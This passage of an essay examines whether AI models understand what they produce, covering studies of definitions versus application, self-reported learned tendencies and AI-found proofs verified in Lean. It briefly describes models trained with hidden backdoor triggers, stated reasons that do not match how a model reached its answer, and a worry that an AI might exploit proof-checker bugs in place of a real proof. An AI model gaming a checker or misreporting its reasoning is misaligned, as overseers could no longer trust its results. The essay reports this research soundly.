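One study treated a correct definition as the key sign of understanding. It tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to judge whether examples were genuine, produce examples under certain constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the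 concept. Economics students wrote the game theory examples. For the biases, behavioural scientists labelled 40 posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

The average failure rate was 0.55 for judging examples, 0.40 for producing them and 0.40 for editing them. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate on judgements so that guessing, which is wrong half the time, would score 1. The models therefore judged about 28% of the examples wrongly. Failure rates also varied widely between models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet failing on 23% of the examples it had to produce and Qwen2-VL on 62%.

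In the best-known example of a model failing to apply a rule it had stated, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB poem the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. Asked to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it then ended the third line with "soft". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly answered that they don't. Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would give this combination of answers.

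That seems right for this example but too strong in general. Most people can define a palindrome and recognise one, but would struggle to write one about the weather. Ryle's chess player can recite every maxim and still play badly. So people, too, can define and recognise something without being able to produce it, when producing it is difficult. GPT-4o's failure is strange because it only had to find a word that rhymes with "out".

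### Is there anything behind the façade?

Mancoridis and colleagues also had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and separately asked it whether the concept applied. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases, which fits their conclusion that a model may hold conflicting versions of one concept. But DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, contradicted itself in only about 2% of cases, and it still failed to use the concepts about as often as the other models. Its mistakes look more like a consistent misconception, which is the human pattern, or like a disagreement with the people who marked the answers. Reasonable people might disagree, for instance, about whether an angry forum post shows a particular bias.

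Another of their tests had a model write new questions about a concept, answer them and then mark its answers. The scaled rate of disagreement was 0.62. They call this a lower bound because it misses cases where a model marks a wrong answer as right. They count right answers that the model marks as wrong, because they take those to show a misunderstanding too. In their example, Claude correctly answered that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, and then marked the answer wrong. But a person can also lose track of a family tree while checking an answer, and we wouldn't usually conclude that she doesn't know what a cousin is.

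Queloz and Beckmann object to the word "Potemkin" because it implies that there is nothing behind the façade. GPT-4o could explain the rhyme scheme and detect the error, and both take some knowledge of rhyme. The parts of the network that choose the next word may not have used that knowledge. We can't tell from the answers alone whether the circuitry for finding a rhyme was missing, inactive, misapplied or overridden.

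Partial understanding therefore explains the results at least as well as an illusion of understanding does. The models were right in most cases, which would be surprising if they had only definitions. But the main point about testing still holds. A correct definition is good evidence that a person can use a concept, and Mancoridis and colleagues have shown that it was much weaker evidence for these models. When they required several correct judgements as well as a correct definition, the models did only modestly better on ten further questions.

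### Stating a rule learned from examples

A model can repeat a definition of a haiku without having worked anything out, because such definitions appear many times in its training text. Asking for a rule that no text has stated is more informative. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues gave language models further training on the inputs and outputs of functions with meaningless names. For the function 3x + 2, one training example might show that 4 gives 14, and another that 10 gives 32. No example contained the formula. Afterwards, with no examples in the prompt, the models could often write the function's definition. They could also work out the input from an output, such as (14 − 2)/3 = 4 for an output of 14.

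In another experiment, the training examples gave the distances between known cities and an unnamed one. A single distance only places the unnamed city on a circle around the known one, and it usually takes three to fix the location, so the model had to combine facts from separate examples. It could then say that the city was Paris and use this to answer other questions about it. Treutlein and colleagues found that the ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with more complicated rules.

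The models in these results learned to apply a rule and could then state it, unlike in the rhyme example, where they couldn't always apply a rule they could state. When Reber asked people in his experiments on artificial grammars to state the rules they had learned to apply, they mostly couldn't. A solver that can state a rule, invert it and combine it with other knowledge can do more with it than Evans's rat can do with its belief about the poisoned food, which only makes it keep away. For such a solver, the rule has become something like a belief in Evans's sense.

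But a model that gives the formula 3x + 2 has identified the function it computes without describing the procedure it uses. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 correctly identified the function as addition but described the wrong procedure. Researchers would have to look inside the model to show that it multiplies by three and adds two, and they might find a collection of arithmetic heuristics instead.

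Models can also describe tendencies they have learned from examples. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions where the right answer was always the riskier option, though the training data never described it as risky. When they asked the model to describe itself, it used words such as "bold". A model they had trained to write insecure code reported that its code was insecure. They also trained models to behave differently when a trigger was present. Some of these models could tell that their behaviour depended on something unusual, but they couldn't ordinarily say what the trigger was.

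Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) largely ruled out the possibility that such reports come from general theories, as they did in the *Rabbit, Run* study. *Self-Interpretability* applies the method of the study of homes and films to language models. The researchers trained two models to choose between options such as flats or loans according to randomly generated weights. The models could not have worked out random weights from general knowledge of what people look for in a flat, but they could report them with some accuracy. Training them to report their weights made them more accurate, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of decision.

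This ability may be less impressive than it sounds. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-of-Context Reasoning*, Atticus Wang and colleagues (2025) found that in many such cases the extra training had roughly the effect of adding one fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, whatever the question. The pattern pushes the model towards a general concept, such as risk, which would affect both what it chooses and how it describes itself. Davies would recognise this as a common cause, and it makes the model's report true for a good reason. But the model doesn't need to observe its own choices to give that report, and the same pattern might lead it to describe other people as bold too.

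### Right answers with the wrong rule

Asking for the rule can also show that a solver reached a correct answer using a different rule from the intended one. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, using ConceptARC, a set of puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 that each illustrate a simple concept, such as being inside something. The models had to produce the final grid and state the rule that turned the first grid into the second. The researchers then judged whether each stated rule was the intended one, another rule that fitted the examples, or wrong.

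Suppose the shape inside a box disappears in every example, and this shape is also the smallest one in the grid. "Remove the shape inside the box" and "remove the smallest shape" both fit the examples, and both give the right answer if the test grid follows the same pattern. The two rules would give different answers on a test grid whose smallest shape is outside the box.

When the models received the grids as text, the best of them were about as accurate as people, but their rules relied on surface features of this kind considerably more often than people's. When they received the grids as images, their accuracy fell sharply, though they often still stated the intended rule and failed to apply it. A score based only on correct grids would therefore have overstated the models' ability with text and understated it with images.

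The rule a model states may not be the one that produced its grid, as when Claude said it carried the 1. A model that removed the smallest shape might report that it had removed the shape inside the box, because that sounds more like the answer to a puzzle. A surface rule is harder to dismiss, since a model is unlikely to invent an explanation less natural than the true one. A stated rule is probably most useful as a prediction. If a model says it removes the smallest shape, researchers can give it the grid with the tiny shape outside the box and see whether it removes that shape.

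### Teaching

Aristotle thought that the ability to teach is a sign of knowing the cause. Teaching is a stricter test than stating a rule, because a rule that sounds right but is useless won't help the learner. But a solver can teach without a theory. LOOK-UP could copy its table to another machine, which would then do only as well as LOOK-UP. Teaching is therefore evidence of knowing the cause only if the learner succeeds on cases the teacher never covered.

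Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. It can't explain its moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, they looked inside its network for ideas that people could learn. They compared the continuations that AlphaZero preferred with ones it had considered and rejected. If z is the list of numbers that represents a position inside the network, they looked for a direction v such that

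v · z(preferred) > v · z(rejected)

in the positions they were comparing. Such a direction might stand for a concept that guides AlphaZero's choice, but it might also be an accident of those positions.

To filter out accidental concepts, the researchers first tried to teach each one to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They trained it on positions that strongly exemplified the concept, and kept the concept only if the weaker version then chose AlphaZero's moves more often in other positions of the same kind. They also discarded concepts that already seemed to be present in human games.

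They then taught some of the remaining concepts to four grandmasters. Each player first tried to find the best move in a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's choices in positions that illustrated the same concepts, and finally tried new positions. All four did better on these than on the first set, which is striking because they were already among the best players in the world and had studied so few examples.

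Four players are too few to be sure the effect is real or to show how large it is. If each player was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would improve by chance one time in sixteen. They might also have become used to AlphaZero's style in general, without learning any particular concept. A larger study could give half the players positions that share a concept, and the other half positions with equally good AlphaZero moves but no shared concept. If the concepts matter, the first group should improve more.

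Even a clear success would not show that AlphaZero can teach, because the researchers found the concepts and picked the examples, and AlphaZero gave no reasons. Biederman and Shiffrar similarly found the shape that Heimer Carlson had relied on and put it on an instruction sheet. But their novices got a rule in words, while the grandmasters had to work out what the positions had in common. The grandmasters may have learned a new way to recognise good moves without learning why the moves are good. Researchers could test this by asking them to teach the concepts to players who have never seen AlphaZero's examples.

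## Machine proofs that mathematicians struggle to explain

A solver that writes a complete mathematical proof has stated the whole basis for its answer, unlike AlphaZero, which outputs moves without reasons. Yet mathematicians sometimes check a proof, accept it, and still say they don't know why the theorem is true.

The best-known example is the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any flat map on which neighbouring countries must differ in colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered one with the fewest countries. If one of its countries had only three neighbours, we could remove that country, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back in a colour its neighbours don't use. So the map can't contain such a country. Appel and Haken drew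 up a list of well over a thousand arrangements of countries, at least one of which must occur in any such map. They then used computer programs to show, case by case, that none of them can occur.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that no mathematician could survey the whole proof, so believing it meant trusting a machine, much as a physicist trusts an instrument. Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* recounts that confidence in the proof grew over the years, and that a simpler proof, which also used a computer, brought almost universal acceptance. The mathematician Paul Halmos complained instead that it was hard to say what anyone had learned from the proof. More checking couldn't satisfy him, because he didn't doubt the answer. He compared relying on the computer to consulting an oracle, though unlike Deutsch's imaginary oracle, which gives no reasons, this one gave a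 reason for every case.

### Proofs that explain

The philosopher Marc Lange discusses a small theorem about calculators. The keypad has 7, 8 and 9 in the top row, 4, 5 and 6 in the middle and 1, 2 and 3 at the bottom. Typing the digits of any row, column or diagonal in either direction, and then in reverse, gives a six-digit number. The bottom row gives 123321, and the left-hand column, read upwards, gives 147741. There are sixteen such numbers, and all are multiples of 37.

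One way to prove this is to divide each number by 37. For example, 147,741 is 37 × 3,993. After sixteen divisions nobody could doubt the theorem, but it would still look like a coincidence.

Another proof starts from the fact that the digits in any line of the keypad are evenly spaced. Call them a, a + d and a + 2d, where d is negative if the digits go down. The number is then

100,000a + 10,000(a + d) + 1,000(a + 2d) + 100(a + 2d) + 10(a + d) + a

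= 111,111a + 12,210d

= 37 × (3,003a + 330d)

which is a multiple of 37 whatever a and d are. This proof also covers numbers that the theorem doesn't mention. The digits 2, 4 and 6 don't form a line on the keypad, but they are evenly spaced, so 246642 must be a multiple of 37 too. The sixteen divisions give no reason to expect that.

Philosophers disagree about what makes the second proof better. In *Mathematical Explanation* (1978), Mark Steiner argues that an explanatory proof depends on a property that characterises something in the theorem, so we can see how the result changes when we replace that thing with another. Here the property is even spacing. The digits 1, 2 and 4 aren't evenly spaced, so the argument doesn't work for them, and 124421 isn't a multiple of 37. Steiner's criterion is close to Woodward's test, which is usually hard to apply in mathematics.

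According to Kitcher, a proof explains if it belongs to a small set of argument patterns from which mathematicians can derive a great many results. Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu raised a good objection. A single mechanical procedure devised by Alfred Tarski can settle any elementary statement about the real numbers. It unifies a vast number of results, but mathematicians don't think that running it explains them. An AI system that proved everything by one kind of search would raise the same problem.

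Lange thinks a theorem calls for explanation when something about it strikes us, such as all sixteen numbers having a common factor. A proof explains that feature if it derives it from a similar feature of the setup, here that all sixteen come from evenly spaced digits. What strikes people depends partly on what they already know, so on this view the same proof could explain more to one reader than to another.

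The four-colour proof resembles the sixteen divisions. Its cases share a general method, which Kitcher might count in its favour, but nobody has found a common feature that produces the same result in every case.

### A checked theorem and an unchecked paper

Mathematicians now check many machine proofs with Lean, a programming language in which the author has to spell out every inference. A small program called the kernel then accepts or rejects each step. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explains the limits of this check in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but a person still has to confirm that this is the intended statement. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it allows the numbers to be zero, and 0³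 + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of that version, so the more dangerous mistake is a statement that is easier to prove than the intended one.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar Millennium Prize for determining whether a smooth flow can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a 166-page proof that it can, in a version of the problem where an outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on the proof for 88 hours.

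In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, James Maynard of Oxford says that it has been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, says the paper doesn't separate the important parts from the routine ones. He thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting. Both want to know how the steps fit together, which is the kind of grasp that Strevens requires, and neither complains that steps are missing.

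Few mathematicians doubt the result, because OpenAI also published Lean code that compiled. But on 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge reported that the code doesn't match the argument in the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

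If so, the software checked the proof in the code, which is very hard to read, but not the written proof that people have spent weeks reading. The written argument might be correct, but the code is no evidence of that. This is also a reason for caution when asking a solver for its reasons. Like Claude's description of carrying the 1, a written proof can accompany a right answer without being how anyone established it.

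On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a 79-page paper claiming a stronger result, that a Navier–Stokes flow can break down with no outside force. When they posted it, they had not yet released a numerical certificate on which the proof depends.

### Seventeen million lines

On the same day, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns the zeros of a function now named after Riemann, but it also has a consequence for how far the count of primes can stray from a standard estimate. The estimate treats a number near t as having a chance of 1 in ln t of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If P(x) is the number of primes up to x, and E(x) is the estimate, the hypothesis implies that

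|P(x) − E(x)| < √x × ln x / 8π

for every x from 2,657 upwards. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the estimate is too high by 38,263, well within the limit of about 1.1 million. Results like this had long persuaded mathematicians that the hypothesis was true, but however many values of x they checked, there would always be others.

Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, published a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They give four reasons for their "full confidence" in the proof. It uses the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted. Dozens of people have compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches Mathlib's statement exactly. Several proof checkers,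 some written by outsiders in other programming languages, accepted the proof.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) adds that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. The proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis, but only for a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

A bug in one kernel is unlikely to recur in all the others. But people had found several bugs in Lean checkers earlier in 2026, and some worried that an AI system might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner, who wrote one of the checkers, says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he hasn't seen an AI agent try this unless someone asked it to. His checker also has a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming ordinary set theory is consistent. This is stronger evidence than referees could have given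 for a proof of this length.

The check doesn't make the result official, because the Clay institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The check also doesn't show why the hypothesis is true. In their statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to work that will help explain the proof's new ideas.

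### A sketch of the idea

Alpöge does give a sketch of how the proof works. It adapts an argument that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 for a simpler problem resembling Riemann's, in which the task is to limit the number of solutions to an equation. Stepanov built a polynomial that has every solution as a root m times over. A polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, counting repeats, so the number of solutions N satisfies

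N × m ≤ D, and therefore N ≤ D/m

If the degree is 1,000 and each solution counts 50 times, there can be at most 20 solutions. Mathematicians use derivatives, the rates of change from calculus, to make sure that each solution counts multiple times. Whole numbers don't have derivatives, so for a long time nobody could use this argument on the original problem.

In the note, quoted at length in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that a chain of transformations called theta lifts can replace the repeated roots. He had found the idea in a simpler setting and guided Claude to a similar one. Claude then suggested the length of the chain, which is √X for a sum over the numbers up to X. A sum up to a million therefore needs a thousand lifts.

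This may be the beginning of an explanation, but readers can't rely on it yet. Alpöge says in a footnote that he isn't an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense". Most mathematicians are now like Strevens's imaginary person who knows that Newton's laws entail Kepler's but can't see how.

The proof may also be less complicated than its length suggests. Alpöge first said that a written version came to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called this figure a joke and that the real one is about 60,000. Alpöge made the written version long on purpose, and he expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary.

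The mathematician Daniel Litt distinguishes proofs that people can't follow because nobody has explained them well from proofs too complicated to read in a lifetime. If Alpöge is right, his proof is one of the badly explained ones. For example, someone could prove the calculator theorem by writing out the even-spacing argument sixteen times, once for each number, showing every multiplication. That proof would contain the explanation, but a reader could easily miss it.

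### The proof, its finder and its readers

Whether the proof explains the hypothesis is therefore still open. Maksym Radziwiłł, a mathematician at New York University, says the proof doesn't answer the question "why?" at all (The Algorithmic Bridge, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). That is a fair description of the code as it stands. The best evidence that the proof does explain the hypothesis is that its method also covers every Dirichlet L-function. There are infinitely many of these, so the proof can't handle them one by one. It must use something they have in common, which is what Steiner and Lange would look for.

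The finished code is poor evidence of whether Claude understood the proof it found. Claude could make any number of false starts while Lean rejected the bad steps, as Greenblatt's program could with ARC puzzles. But blind guessing would never produce 17 million lines that fit together, just as no feasible table could hold every hour-long conversation, so Claude must have had some good way of choosing what to try. Its suggestion of √X is better evidence of understanding than the proof's length, because Alpöge, an expert, hadn't thought of it. Still, Alpöge chose the approach, so the result is evidence about him and Claude together.

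OpenAI's agents seem to have worked with less guidance, though how much they had is in dispute. Buckmaster believes that OpenAI knew about the approach he and Alpöge were taking to Navier–Stokes. OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs.

A better test would be to ask what happens when the problem changes. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function that shares an important symmetry with Riemann's zeta function but lacks its direct connection with prime numbers, and has zeros where the Riemann hypothesis would forbid them. Any correct proof of the hypothesis must therefore fail at some step when applied to this function. A solver that understands the proof should be able to find that step and explain what goes wrong. An examiner could ask either Claude or Alpöge to do this.

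By that standard, mathematicians didn't yet understand the proof at the end of November. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Work on understanding it has started, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written a draft guide to the mathematics in the proof. For Navier–Stokes, Buckmaster says the introduction to his and Alpöge's own rushed September paper at least contains all the key ideas.

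If mathematicians understood the proofs, we would expect them to use the methods on other problems, much as Hills expects someone who understands an explanation to give similar ones. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the Riemann proof is too long and rough for anyone to say whether its ideas will apply to other problems. The 79-page paper on Navier–Stokes isn't clear evidence of reuse either, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had been developing their own approach before OpenAI released its proof.

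Using a theorem is much easier than using the method that proved it. Hundreds of papers assume the Riemann Hypothesis or its generalised version, and many of their conclusions now hold without that assumption, whether or not anyone understands the proof. In October, another of OpenAI's proofs simplified the research of Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London. He is glad to have the answer but doesn't know whether anyone understands the proof, according to Vedomosti's *FT*, which summarises a Financial Times report.

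### Answers before reasons

Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, said in a lecture at Caltech on 9 October that optimising problem-solving alone is now "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics", The Indian Express reports. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore but aren't their destination. Failed attempts and partial progress can teach mathematicians more than the solution does, and mathematicians may never make those attempts if a machine solves the problem first.

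Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement on 11 September. They criticised the "misaligned goals" of AI companies and mathematicians, and argued that ideas conceived by AI never fully come to life unless trained mathematicians develop them and connect them with the rest of the subject. Their argument is partly about people, because a field that stops training mathematicians will have nobody to do that work.

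Others welcome answers that arrive before an explanation. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, said in an interview before Alpöge's announcement that a well-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be a great achievement even if nobody understood it at first. He expected researchers to study it piece by piece. Head Topics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* contrasts him with Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who said an unreadable Lean proof wouldn't count as a proof of the hypothesis for him. Marcus du Sautoy, a British mathematician, says that AI helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years, and that without it he would probably have died not knowing the answer.

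In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), a post on his blog, the number theorist Frank Calegari takes a position between these. He tells his students that understanding is the goal, but he calls the news amazing and looks forward to learning about the proof as mathematicians come to understand it. In Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why*, Brian Conrad of Stanford calls it outrageous to release a proof that its author doesn't fully understand. Calegari compares Alpöge to someone who has found the right book in a library of every possible book and doesn't claim to have written it.

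Almost everyone on both sides wants an explanation, but they disagree about whether having the answer early makes the explanation harder to find. A finished proof, even a bad one, gives people something definite to simplify, and they no longer have to worry that the theorem is false. But it also removes much of the fame that used to draw people to the problem. Tao proposes giving less credit for being first and more for finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof".

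The four-colour theorem suggests that this work can take a long time. Mathematicians have had a proof for fifty years, and Tao says they still don't have a conceptually clear one. Nobody knows whether such a proof exists. The Riemann proof may be easier to improve, because it seems to draw heavily on existing theory. For that reason, Ana Caraiani of Imperial College, Kim's supervisor, calls it largely a victory for human mathematics. AI could also help explain proofs. Adam Brown of Google DeepMind hopes it will become better than people at both finding and interpreting them.
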